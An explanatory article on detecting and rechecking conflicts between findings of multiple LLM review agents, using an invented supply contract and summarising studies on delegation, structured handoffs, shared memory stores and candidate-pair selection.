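# Finding and rechecking conflicts between the findings of several LLM agents

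## What it means for reviewing agents to disagree

A language model can review a long contract alone, or several copies of the model can each review a part of it. Each of these copies is an agent, a language model working with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text available to it when it answers. A specialist agent reviews one part of the document or one kind of question, such as payment terms or data protection. A lead agent assigns the work and combines the agents' findings. A finding is what an agent reports about a clause or requirement, ideally with the passage that supports it, for example "the customer has 30 days to pay (clause 7.2)".

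Two findings will eventually conflict. For example, one agent may report that the customer has 30 days to pay while another reports 45. The lead agent, which may have read neither passage, must then decide whether to correct one of the findings, warn a lawyer, or leave both alone. The right choice depends on why the findings differ, which is seldom clear from the findings themselves.

Length is not the only reason to divide a document among agents. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts software requirements with five specialist agents, one each for safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility. All five run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions. Each handles one concern because a model with one very broad prompt may overlook the constraints specific to that concern. Cheng and colleagues also wanted the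 agents to disagree, because a single agent tends to make a trade-off without mentioning it. The agents then negotiate over their conflicts. Contract review has also moved towards specialist agents. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes PAKTON, a 2025 system that analyses long agreements through a pipeline of agents with fixed roles.

Dividing the work can make the final report less likely to flag conflicts, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files of 11 due-diligence tasks. They compared a single agent with a lead agent that had to delegate all the reading. With delegation, the agents together read both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent, but the final report flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2%. An agent can summarise its own documents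 accurately and still leave out a figure that conflicts with one in another agent's documents, because the figure looks unremarkable on its own.

### An invented contract with four conflicts

The following contract is invented. A manufacturer supplies a water company with monitoring equipment, and with the software that runs it, for an annual fee. The contract has a main body, a Schedule B on prices and invoices, and one later amendment, which replaces clause 9. No clause lays down whether the main body or a schedule prevails where they differ. Specialist agents review the parts, and the lead agent receives these findings among many others:

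| Subject | One agent's finding | Another agent's finding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment | The customer must pay within 30 days (clause 7.2) | The customer must pay within 45 days (Schedule B) |
| (b) Liability | The cap is 100% of annual fees (clause 9) | The cap is 150% of annual fees (Amendment 1) |
| (c) System logs | The supplier must delete logs after 30 days (clause 11) | The supplier must keep logs for 12 months (clause 14) |
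| (d) Termination | The supplier must give 60 days' notice (clause 16.1) | The supplier must give 30 days' notice (clause 16.2) |

The rows look alike: one subject, two numbers. They have four different causes.

The liability pair is a misreading, a conflict that exists only because at least one agent got the document wrong. Amendment 1 raised the cap to 150%, and the agent that reported 100% missed the amendment. The lead agent should correct that finding, and the contract needs no change. Checking that agent's other findings would also be sensible, since it may have missed the amendment there too.

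The payment pair is a source contradiction, meaning that the document itself states two incompatible things as fact. Both agents copied their passages correctly. On day 38, an unpaid invoice is overdue under clause 7.2 but not yet due under Schedule B. Rereading the contract can't settle the true payment period because the contract does not contain one. The lead agent should show both passages to a person, who can ask the parties what they meant and have them fix the text. It should not pick the 30 days without reporting the conflict just because a main body looks more authoritative than a schedule.

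Saint-Dizier, writing about requirements documents, traces such contradictions to lapses of attention, overwork, changes to rules and equipment when nobody tracks which passages depend on them, and too little checking when several authors write one text. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh (1996), in *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management*, note that people who develop a specification together often hold inconsistent views of the system. If two of them write different parts, someone who reads only one part may never learn of the other view. Specialist agents also read only their own parts, so two of them can disagree even when each reports its part accurately.

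Row (c) holds incompatible requirements, which are correctly reported demands that cannot all be met in at least one possible situation. The two log clauses, 11 and 14, each make sense alone, one for data protection and the other for audit, but from day 31 the supplier must break one of them. A person has to change or narrow one of them, perhaps by exempting the logs that auditors need. The payment pair is different because a customer who pays on day 20 satisfies both terms, but the contract still contains two answers to one question of fact.

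The words "in some possible situation" matter too. Suppose one clause requires the supplier to attend every fault within four hours and another bars site visits at night. The supplier can comply with both until a fault occurs at midnight. A reviewer who asks only whether both clauses can hold on a normal day will miss the conflict.

The two findings on termination are an apparent conflict, meaning that they look incompatible until an exception, a definition or an order of precedence resolves the difference. Clause 16.1 sets a general rule of 60 days, but clause 16.2 allows 30 days if the customer has not paid. The second agent left that condition out of its finding. The lead agent should restore the condition, combine the two findings and close the item. Sending the pair to a lawyer as a contradiction would be a false alarm, and a lawyer who receives enough false alarms will stop reading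 the flags.

Which of these cases a pair belongs to depends on text that neither finding quotes. If the contract had a clause that gave the main body precedence over the schedules, the payment pair would be an apparent conflict, and the answer would be 30 days. If Amendment 1 stated the new cap without replacing clause 9, and nothing else gave the amendment priority, the liability pair might be a source contradiction instead. In both variations, the wording of the two findings would be the same as it is now.

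### Two older practices

People faced this problem long before language models existed. In requirements engineering, which establishes what a system must do before anyone builds it, *Requirements validation through viewpoint resolution* (Leite and Freeman, 1991) proposed collecting requirements from different viewpoints and examining the differences as an early check. *Viewpoints* (Finkelstein, Kramer and colleagues, 1992) turned the idea into a framework. Each viewpoint in it holds one owner's partial knowledge of the system in whatever notation suits that owner, along with a work plan and a record of what the owner has done.

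Finkelstein and colleagues give the example of a team designing a lift. Jane's diagram at one point lists "doors" as a part of "doors", an error that a check within her own viewpoint will catch. Later she lists the parts of the doors as frame, motor, sensor and slides, while Tom, who is responsible for the doors, lists frame, motor, sensor and base. Each diagram is consistent on its own, so only a check between the viewpoints reveals the difference. Jane and Tom then "will have to fight out" which is right. Specialist agents closely resemble these viewpoints, and Cheng and colleagues cite the framework as a forerunner of their own system.

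Two years later Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues (1994), in *Co-ordinating Distributed ViewPoints*, argued that a team need not keep its viewpoints consistent at every moment. It can let them diverge and apply explicit consistency rules when a relationship starts to matter. They also showed that the same broken rule can need different repairs at different times. In their scenario, a rule fails because Anne's diagram marks one process as having a more detailed diagram elsewhere, and no such diagram exists. At the start, Bob has not drawn it yet, so he should draw it. When the same rule fails again at the end, Bob and a colleague have agreed to merge their diagrams and have deleted Bob's, so redrawing it would undo their work.

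Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which pool the results of many medical studies. Its handbook requires at least two people to extract outcome data from each study report independently. When their answers differ, they discuss the difference and, if they can't agree, another person arbitrates. If that fails, the reviewers ask the study's authors, and the published review reports any disagreement that remains. The handbook also warns that a single report can contradict itself, and advises reviewers to decide beforehand which section takes precedence when it does.

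Duplicate work takes longer, but there is some evidence that it reduces errors. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a methodological review, reports a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues on 30 trials. Two independent extractors had an error rate 21.7 percentage points lower than one extractor whose work a second person verified, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled medical results were nearly the same with either method, so many of the avoided errors would not have changed a conclusion.

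Researchers who study AI systems still use double review with an adjudicator. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of 40 software systems, two reviewers labeled each item without seeing each other's labels, and a third resolved all 604 disagreements after reading both reviewers' reasons. A lead agent that receives conclusions without reasons is worse placed to settle disagreements than this third reviewer.

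### What agreement and disagreement are worth

A conflict between two findings is a reason to recheck them, but it does not identify an agent at fault. In the invented contract, only the pair of liability findings involves an agent that got the document wrong, and the figures "100%" and "150%" don't show which agent it was. Both would have been wrong if a second amendment had set the cap at 125%.

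Cochrane's extractors read the same report and fill in the same form, and in Cochrane's experience most of their disagreements come from an error by one of them. Specialist agents often read different parts of a document, so a larger share of their conflicts probably comes from the document itself. This makes it less reasonable to treat every conflict between agents as a misreading until something shows otherwise. The share will vary with how well the document is drafted.

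Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times, and found that agreement among the answers predicted correctness only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On a graduate-level science test, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and repeated answers from one model differ from findings from several agents, though the two are similar when the agents are copies of one model with different instructions.

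Agents built on different models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, at least about double the study's baselines. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on legal questions and found that those that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model. When agents share a failure in this way, their findings contain no conflict for anyone to notice.

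When a document is divided among agents, often only one agent reads a given clause. In that case, the absence of a conflict over the clause should not count as agreement, because there were no other findings to compare.

### The procedure, step by step

A system that handles these conflicts works through six steps:

1. Report: each specialist agent sends the lead agent its findings, with the passages they rest on.
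2. Pair: the system looks for findings that bear on the same matter and might be incompatible. Each such pair is a candidate conflict, which nobody has yet confirmed.
3. Sort: the system makes a provisional judgment about the cause, using the four cases above.
4. Choose: the system decides which candidate conflicts deserve a second look, which should go straight to a person, and which it can leave.
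5. Recheck: an agent carries out a targeted recheck, a second review that covers only the disputed item and the passages that bear on it.
6. Decide: the lead agent corrects a finding, joins two findings with the condition that reconciles them, or reports a real clash to a person.

The liability cap shows how the steps fit together. The system receives two findings, with clause 9 and Amendment 1 attached, and pairs them because they give different percentages for the cap. It classifies the pair as a probable misreading because an amendment is involved, and chooses it for a recheck because a liability cap can be worth a great deal of money. The rechecking agent receives clause 9, the amendment and any clause on how amendments take effect, but not the pages on pump maintenance. It reports that the amendment replaces clause 9, and the lead agent corrects the cap to 150%.

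The sorting in step 3 is a guess, and the recheck may overturn it. If the rechecking agent had found that only one party signed the amendment, the pair of findings would have gone to a lawyer. The system should therefore keep the original findings next to the decision, as Cochrane advises reviewers to keep their data "as extracted" alongside the agreed version. Documents also change after review. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh warn that a resolved inconsistency may not stay resolved as a specification evolves. In the supply contract, a second amendment could reopen the question of the cap after the lead agent had closed it.

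## Dividing the document and reporting findings so that conflicts stay visible

Whoever builds the system must first decide what each agent reads and what it must report. Both decisions affect whether later steps can find conflicts, because a lead agent that receives only one of two conflicting figures can't compare them.

A builder can divide the work by question, so that every agent reads the whole document but checks different things, or by page. An agent that reads the whole document sees both passages in any contradiction, even if its questions concern only one of them. If the pages are divided, the two passages may go to different agents, so that no agent sees both.

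### Dividing the questions

Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, compared one agent with a team of three on 300 credit assessment memos, in which a lender records the case for a credit limit. A program generated each memo, about 1,100 words long, from a record in a public dataset of credit card customers, so Liu knew where every defect was. The agents had to check each memo against six written requirements. One requires every income figure in the affordability calculation to match the monthly income in the Employment section. Of the 1,800 resulting checks, 664 have a defect and 1,136 are clean.

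All the defects are inconsistencies within a memo. In a bare defect, two statements differ. For example, one memo gives monthly income as 23,200 Taiwan dollars in one place and 46,900 in another. A masked defect comes with an explanation. One memo gives an income of 37,000 and then tests affordability on 31,700, with a note that the lower figure leaves out overtime. The note makes the sentence look fine, but other facts in the memo contradict it. The remaining defects are wrong sums and ratios.

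Liu ran four arrangements, with the same model and the same wording of the requirements in each comparison:

- Single agent: one agent checks all six requirements in one call.
- Team: three agents each receive the whole memo and two of the requirements. They have no roles, no lead agent and no discussion.
- Scoped team: as above, but each agent also sees the four requirements it does not have to check, with a note that other reviewers judge them.
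- Three draws: the single agent's prompt runs three times on the same memo. Liu counted a flag either when at least two draws agreed on it (majority) or when any draw raised it (any).

For each model, the table gives the percentage of defects missed, then the percentage of clean checks that produced a false alarm. The last column shows the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) relative to the single agent.

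| Arrangement | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 38.7 / 16.0 | 20.8 / 4.7 | 17.5 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 1 |
| Team | 26.7 / 25.4 | 16.6 / 7.6 | 12.3 / 2.5 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Scoped team | 24.7 / 27.3 | 18.5 / 6.2 | 14.2 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 2.3–2.55 |
| Three draws, majority | 41.1 / 14.0 | 16.0 / 4.8 | 15.7 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.0–3.1 |
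| Three draws, any | 14.6 / 35.1 | 4.4 / 17.4 | 7.1 / 2.9 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 3.0–3.1 |

On three of the four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the masked defects than the single agent did, though after correction for multiple tests the gain was statistically significant on only two. The team also raised more false alarms on all four models. On the fourth model, Sonnet, the single agent already found almost every defect, so the team added only false alarms.

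To weigh the two errors together, Liu used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defects caught (H) and the share of clean checks left alone (1 − F, where F is the false-alarm rate):

B = (H + 1 − F) / 2

For Haiku's team this gives (0.877 + 0.975) / 2 = 0.926, against 0.906 for the single agent. The change was 0.02 or less on every model, and on Sonnet the score fell. Most likely, agents with fewer requirements flagged more readily but were no better at telling good from bad, although Liu's data don't establish this. The measure also makes the team look better than it should, because it weights both types of error equally and real files contain far fewer defects than these memos.

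Many of the extra false alarms arose because agents did not know what the other agents were checking. Sonnet's team raised 15 false alarms, most of them from the agent that checked income figures, which objected to a sentence adding a housing allowance to monthly income. Another agent had the requirement that covered that sentence. The single agent, which saw both requirements, never made this mistake. When each agent was told what the others covered, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 15 to 3 and Haiku's from 28 to 15, the same number as Haiku's single agent. This added about 160 to 250 tokens per call. It did not help the smallest model, and Haiku's team caught about 2 percentage points fewer defects with the added text than without it.

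Of the 28 false alarms that Haiku's team raised, 17 quoted a sentence that was defective, but under a different requirement. A lead agent could still use such a flag if it read the quotation as well as the verdict.

Running the single agent three times and keeping every flag missed fewer defects than the team did on all four models. It also had higher balanced accuracy on the two Claude models, by 0.024 and 0.011. The comparison is less well controlled on the Qwen models, because Liu had to raise the randomness setting to get three different answers. Three runs use more tokens than the team but the same number of calls, so anyone who proposes a team for a document of this length should have to show that it beats three runs of a single agent.

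These results depend on the prompt. Liu told every agent to take each requirement once, write at most three sentences about it and not return to it. Without that instruction, on 100 of the memos, the 27B Qwen team's gain in defects caught fell to 0.4 points, and its false-alarm rate rose to 12.3 points above the single agent's. The memos are also short and synthetic, and Liu tested only one way of pairing the requirements. No two members of the team judged the same requirement, so their verdicts could never conflict. The study therefore measures how division affects the search for contradictions inside a document, not the comparison of agents' findings.

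### Dividing the pages

Any current model can take in a 1,100-word memo at once, but the files in a company sale are too long for that, so people usually give different agents different folders. Zhang and colleagues, whose main result is in the opening section, traced what happens to a conflict when the files are divided this way.

Their 11 due-diligence tasks come from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In these tasks, agents read a directory of documents and write a report on red flags. To plant a conflict, they changed a recurring figure, such as a company's annual revenue, in some folders but not in others. They made five to seven such changes in each task. The agents got the ordinary instructions, with no hint of the changes. A report passed if it flagged the discrepancy, called for someone to reconcile it, and compared the two numbers accurately.

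The agents worked under three delegation policies. Without delegation, a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, the lead agent could read documents itself, create specialist agents and give them overlapping assignments. With required delegation, specialist agents read assigned parts of the directory, and the lead could not open the documents. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) each ran every policy twice on comparable budgets, giving 438 observations per policy.

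The measure that follows a conflict through the system is Pair Recall. At any stage it is the share of planted conflicts for which both conflicting figures are present:

Pair Recall at a stage = (conflicts with both figures in the evidence at that stage) / (all planted conflicts)

Reporting only one of the two conflicting figures gets no credit. Both figures can appear without any agent noticing the conflict, since they may come from different agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted detection separately.

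| Stage | No delegation | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures in the sources the agents opened | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both in the specialist agents' reports | none used | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Both in the lead agent's evidence | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Conflict flagged in the final report | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

As people would expect, required delegation led to more of the conflicting figures being read. The specialist agents together opened both figures in 301 of 438 cases, compared with 220 for the single agent. But only 35.2% of those 301 pairs reached the lead agent through the specialists' reports. The single agent also failed to report most of the conflicts it had read, even though it had both figures in its context.

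A figure can be lost at the handoff even if no agent misreads anything, because a figure that looks unremarkable in its own folder is easy to leave out of a report on red flags. Reports omitted at least one of the two figures 73.2% of the time when different agents had read them, compared with 50.5% when one agent had read both.

The final report also missed conflicts among the 107 pairs that did reach the lead. It flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when one specialist agent had supplied both figures, but 17.1% when the figures came from two agents. These published percentages correspond to about 52 of 72 cases and 6 of 35. The total of 58 matches the number of conflicts detected under required delegation, so the lead apparently never caught one without having received both figures.

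A single agent working without delegation flagged 28.6% of those 35 conflicts and 33.3% of the other 72, so the 35 were not much harder in themselves. Most of the gap more likely arises because an agent that has read both figures can notice the conflict and report it, while a lead agent with two separate reports has to make the connection itself. The study can't confirm this, because the agents' own choices about what to read and report determined which group each case fell into.

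Optional delegation had the best detection rate for all three models, but this is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. The two GPT models created specialist agents in fewer than half of their runs, and those agents' reports contained both figures in only 1 of 146 cases per model. The lead agent did most of the reading. Haiku, however, delegated in every run, and its detection rate nearly doubled, from 15.8% to 30.1%. With all three models, the policy let the lead agent open the documents.

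The study has other limits. Required delegation forced the lead to delegate, divided the sources and barred the lead from reading them, and any of these changes could have caused the harm. All the conflicts are numerical, and there are only two runs per model. Several conflicts share each task, so the observations are not independent. Zhang and colleagues chose the checkpoints for one model's required runs after the fact, and found three passes that the grading model had awarded for the wrong comparison. They graded only the planted conflicts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. None of the three models is its developer's strongest.

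The evidence so far suggests that stronger models do not close the gap. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four documents. In a licence agreement, for instance, one section capped an indemnity at 200% and another removed the cap for data breaches. Either one agent read the whole document, or five agents read separate sections and the system merged their reviews. Nine of the ten model configurations could find such contradictions with a single agent, missing between 21% and 38% of them. When the document was divided, the same nine missed between 74% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning did best on the divided documents, but it still missed 74%, compared with 23% as a single agent.

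Fukui found after collecting the data that the section labels in the agents' assignments came from an earlier project and did not match these documents. A smaller re-run with correct labels, on two documents and one model, is therefore more trustworthy. In that re-run, detection fell from 87.5% to 15.0%. No agent knew that others existed or could see the whole document, so this design probably overstates the loss in a system with a capable lead. The result does show that even good specialist agents need someone who can compare the parts of the document.

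### Who should read what

If the document fits comfortably in one context window, at least one agent should read all of it. Specialist agents can still work on their own questions, and to catch more, a builder can run the whole-document agent several times.

For longer files, assignments should overlap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when one agent had read both conflicting figures, required delegation flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, against 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When different agents had read the two figures, required delegation flagged 10.0%, against 18.9% for the single agent. Full overlap is impractical, though, because a file in ten parts has 45 pairs, and assigning an agent to each pair would mean reading every part nine times.

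A builder therefore has to choose which overlaps to include. One option is to give every agent the passages that govern the rest, such as definitions, amendments and any order of precedence. In the invented supply contract, the agent that reported the old liability cap would then have had Amendment 1. Another option is to add an agent that follows one subject through the whole file. A payment agent would read clause 7.2 and Schedule B together and could report the 30 and the 45 days as one finding. Nobody has measured how much these two overlaps help, but they are meant for the cases where required delegation did worst.

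The lead agent should be able to open the documents because it needs to look up a passage when two findings concern the same subject or a summary seems too thin to rely on. It doesn't need to reread every document. The results for optional delegation support giving the lead agent this access, but they don't separate the effect of access from that of other factors.

Each agent should also know what the others cover, as in Liu's scoped team. In the supply contract, if the agent reviewing termination knew that another was reviewing payment, it would have less reason to raise a point about late invoices that belongs in the payment review. But an agent that notices something odd outside its own questions should still report it, along with the passage.

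### What a finding should contain

Once an agent has read the right pages, it has to report its finding in enough detail for someone else to compare it with other findings. Short prose summaries do this badly, and the details they leave out are fairly predictable.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied handoffs between agents in 36 invented scenarios, including legal, medical and scheduling work. Each handoff had to carry facts that the next agent needed, along with phrases that qualified those facts or limited their use, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". When the summary was limited to 25 words, three models entirely dropped between 25% and 39% of these phrases but none of the facts. The study concerns privacy, and 25 words is a severe limit, but the condition missing from the finding on clause 16.2 of the supply contract, "if the customer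 has not paid", is the same sort of phrase.

A handoff can also weaken a requirement without dropping it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that handoffs turned conditions that had to be met before any action into caveats that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. When the researchers passed on the state of each condition directly, every condition survived. Such losses grow with repeated handoffs. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a study of six models, traced most of the loss over successive handoffs to agents summarizing earlier summaries. That loss went away when the agents wrote each summary from the original record.

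These results favour a structured record that travels unchanged from the specialist agent to the lead. For the payment pair in the supply contract, the two records might look like this:

| Field | Main-body agent | Schedule B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Time for paying an invoice | Time for paying an invoice |
| Value | 30 | 45 |
| Unit | Days from the invoice date | Days from the invoice date |
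| Scope | Every invoice under the contract | Every invoice under the contract |
| Condition | None in clause 7.2 | None in Schedule B |
| Force | The customer must | The customer must |
| Quotation | "The Customer shall pay each invoice within 30 days of its date." | "The Customer shall pay every invoice within 45 days of its date." |
| Location | Main body, clause 7.2 | Schedule B, paragraph 3 |
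| Pages read | Main body, clauses 1 to 8 | Schedule B |

The two records describe the same duty, starting date and invoices, but give different numbers of days. If Schedule B applied only to spare parts, the scope field would show that, and the pair might be a general rule with an exception. If clause 7.2 counted working days, its 30 days would be about 42 calendar days, and the records would differ by only about three days. A report that gave only the numbers 30 and 45 would leave out the information needed to tell these cases apart.

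The wording of the condition field matters because the lead needs to know what the agent checked. An agent that has read only eight clauses can support "None in clause 7.2", but "None" would imply that no exception exists anywhere in the contract. A blank is worse, because the lead can't tell whether the agent found no condition or never looked for one. The last row serves the same purpose for the whole assignment by showing which pages the agent has covered.

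With the quotation and location, a short program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the document, and a later reviewer can open the right page to check the finding. The program can catch invented text, but not an agent's misunderstanding of a sentence it copied correctly.

Labelled fields alone may achieve little. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 synthetic requests with mandatory requirements, which one agent had to pass on to the agents that made the decision. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, and nobody tampering with the messages, 62.5% of runs with free-text handoffs ended in a decision that broke a requirement, compared with 56.2% of runs with labelled fields. The rate fell to 14.6% when the agent had to give a word-for-word quotation and a rule that a program could test, and the program discarded unsupported items and checked the final decision.

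Most of that improvement came from the system declining to decide, which it did in 35.4% of those runs. The share of fully correct decisions rose only from 43.8% to 47.9%. With two other models, a version of the checked list with digital signatures produced more violations than ordinary labelled fields in the same conditions (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%). A structured record still seems worth having because a program can check it, but the effect of those checks should be measured with the model in use.

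A good format doesn't help if no agent reports the figure. Specialist agents in the due-diligence study omitted numbers because nothing looked wrong with them, and a 45-day payment term looks ordinary. The builder should therefore give each agent a list of subjects on which it must file a record whether or not it sees a problem. For a contract, the list might cover amounts, percentages, deadlines, notice periods, caps, and duties to keep or delete something. Zhang and colleagues leave tests of new reporting rules to future work, so the support for this rule is their observation of where figures were lost. A long contract could also yield hundreds of records, most of them unremarkable and too many for a lead agent to compare by reading through them.

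### Keeping both claims on file

Hundreds of records need a shared store, but many ordinary stores handle conflicts by overwriting the earlier value. If the Schedule B agent finishes last, its 45 days replaces the 30 before anyone has seen the conflict.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a store that keeps both claims when two conflict. Each claim has a value, a confidence level, a time, links to the evidence, and a key made up of a namespace, a subject and a predicate (the property in question). In the paper's example, two branches of a task record different deadlines for the same project, 25 March and 26 March 2026. A deadline can have only one value, so a program groups the two claims into an explicit conflict. A later step may choose one of them or decline to choose, but it cannot alter what the store holds.

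An agent makes a correction by retracting either one entry or every entry that makes the same claim, including copies that arrive later. For the liability cap in the supply contract, the system could retract the 100% figure after a recheck and still keep the record that an agent once reported it. A late report from another agent that had missed the amendment could not restore the figure.

Volkov and colleagues tested the design on 282 benchmark questions whose source material contains conflicting facts. StateFuse displayed the contradiction every time, while a store that kept only the latest value never did. Both answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, because the right answer was usually the latest fact. When agents review a contract, the latest record only shows which agent finished last, so recency doesn't indicate which finding is right. In 50 synthetic tasks that allowed some checking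 before the final answer, stores that kept both values and left close cases undecided reached 100% success. The overwriting store reached 60% and gave confident wrong answers in the rest.

A plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse in both tests, so a builder can get most of the benefit by not deleting anything. StateFuse's more elaborate design has an advantage when a correction has to reach copies whose exact identifiers are unknown.

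None of this tests detection. StateFuse finds a conflict by comparing values under one key, so it displays every conflict in the benchmark because the claims already have matching keys. Agents that read a contract have to create the keys themselves. If one files the 30 days under "payment term" and another files the 45 days under "invoice due date", StateFuse won't compare them. The log clauses are harder because "delete after 30 days" and "keep for 12 months" are different duties that could properly have different keys, yet the supplier can't obey both.

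Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a program to choose between conflicting claims. It scores each claim on how recent it is, what kind of evidence supports it and how reliable the agent has been, and keeps both claims when the scores are close. On a set of 495 question-answering cases, wrong replacements fell from 12.2% of the decided cases under overwriting to 3.9%, but the share of cases decided also fell, from 89.5% to 20.6%. These experiments again began with competing claims already grouped together, so they don't test detection either. The scoring would also suit the payment pair poorly, because neither the time of a finding nor an agent's track record shows whether a main body prevails over a schedule.

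One shared store has been tested for detecting contradictions. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in the documentation of each of 16 software projects, half of them between files. Agents added short messages to the store, with references to the supporting passages, and could search one another's messages but not edit or delete any. With Claude-5-Sonnet, one agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight found 57.5%. In a parallel test with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 4.1% with one agent to 29.4% with sixteen, while two designs that fed all the agents' output into each agent's context never exceeded 7%.

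The scoring was generous because it counted a contradiction as found if the reported pair included the altered passage, even if the other passage was wrong, and it did not penalize extra reports. Agents that reported more pairs could therefore score higher without being more accurate, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. Eight agents also used more computation than one. Even so, the result shows that adding agents need not hide contradictions, despite the losses under required delegation. In this design, every agent could search the whole collection and look up the evidence behind another agent's message, whereas the lead under required delegation could not open any documents.

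## Finding the pairs of findings that conflict

After the specialist agents file their findings, the system looks for conflicts in two steps. It first chooses which pairs of findings to compare, then judges whether each pair conflicts.

The choosing is necessary because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of findings. With n findings there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an industrial system with 37 requirements. They make 666 pairs, already too many for the experts in the study to review. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the OpenAI Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Those rules make 405 × 404 / 2 = 81,810 pairs.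 The local government policies that As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied in *CLASH* contain 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.54 million.

Few of these pairs conflict, and most are unrelated. In one sample of 100 requirement pairs from the study of dependencies, 78 were unrelated and one conflicted. When conflicts are this rare, even an accurate judge's flags are mostly false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the Model Spec's pairs would raise about 800 false alarms.

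The system should select pairs generously and leave strict judgment to a later step, because a pair that isn't selected is never judged. In *CLASH*, a similarity search first cuts the 1.54 million pairs to about 31,000. A small model then keeps any pair that looks even slightly contradictory, which leaves 490. These include 92 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted and several hundred harmless pairs. A second model call judges each of the 490 more carefully.

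### Choosing which pairs to compare

If the agents file structured records, a program can find many of the possible conflicts without using a language model. It groups records that have the same subject, converts their values to the same unit and looks for differences. It can easily find the payment pair in the supply contract because both records give the time for paying an invoice, one as 30 days and the other as 45. A few hundred records make tens of thousands of pairs, which a program can compare almost instantly.

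Exact matching also avoids pairing statements that are worded alike but concern different things. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a cancer drug that inhibits two proteins at different concentrations. The sentences reporting these two results are nearly identical and contain different numbers, but they don't conflict because they concern different proteins. A program that matches on both the drug and the protein won't pair them.

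The weakness is that agents must use the same labels. One remedy is to give them a fixed list. Velsh, Petrovic and Knoll (2026), in *Stateful Multi-Agent LLMs for Cross-View Interface Alignment*, had agents draw three kinds of diagram of a car's child-detection system, using signal names and data types from an industry catalogue. With fixed names, consistency between two diagrams can be measured as the share of components in one that also exist in the other. When a program checked only that each diagram was well formed, the share was 41%. It rose to 97% when another agent compared the diagrams and sent mismatches back for correction. The 97% was measured after several rounds of repair on a single scenario, so it doesn't measure how many mismatches the agent noticed. The paper's abstract and results table are also inconsistent about one of the baselines.

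Many systems choose pairs by text similarity instead. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. The system then compares each text only with its nearest neighbours, or with those whose similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.85 in QUARE. Sami and colleagues kept the 25 nearest neighbours of each clause, which gave them 31,000 pairs.

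A similarity threshold can miss a conflict like the one between the log clauses. Suppose clause 11 reads "The Supplier shall delete system logs after 30 days" and clause 14 reads "Records of monitoring activity must remain available to auditors for 12 months". They share almost no words. Clause 11 will probably resemble other clauses on deletion and privacy more than it resembles clause 14, so a threshold high enough to exclude unrelated pairs may exclude this one too.

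*CLASH* includes two remedies. The first is to begin each clause with a sentence explaining what it governs and whom it binds, before computing the embedding. On a university's regulations, this raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct match among the 20 nearest neighbours from 74% to 98%, but on the local government policies only from 80% to 81%. The second is to have a model write an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and to search for texts close to that clause too. This raised the local government figure to 88%. For clause 11, the imaginary clause might be "The Supplier shall keep system logs for longer than 30 days", which is much closer to clause 14.

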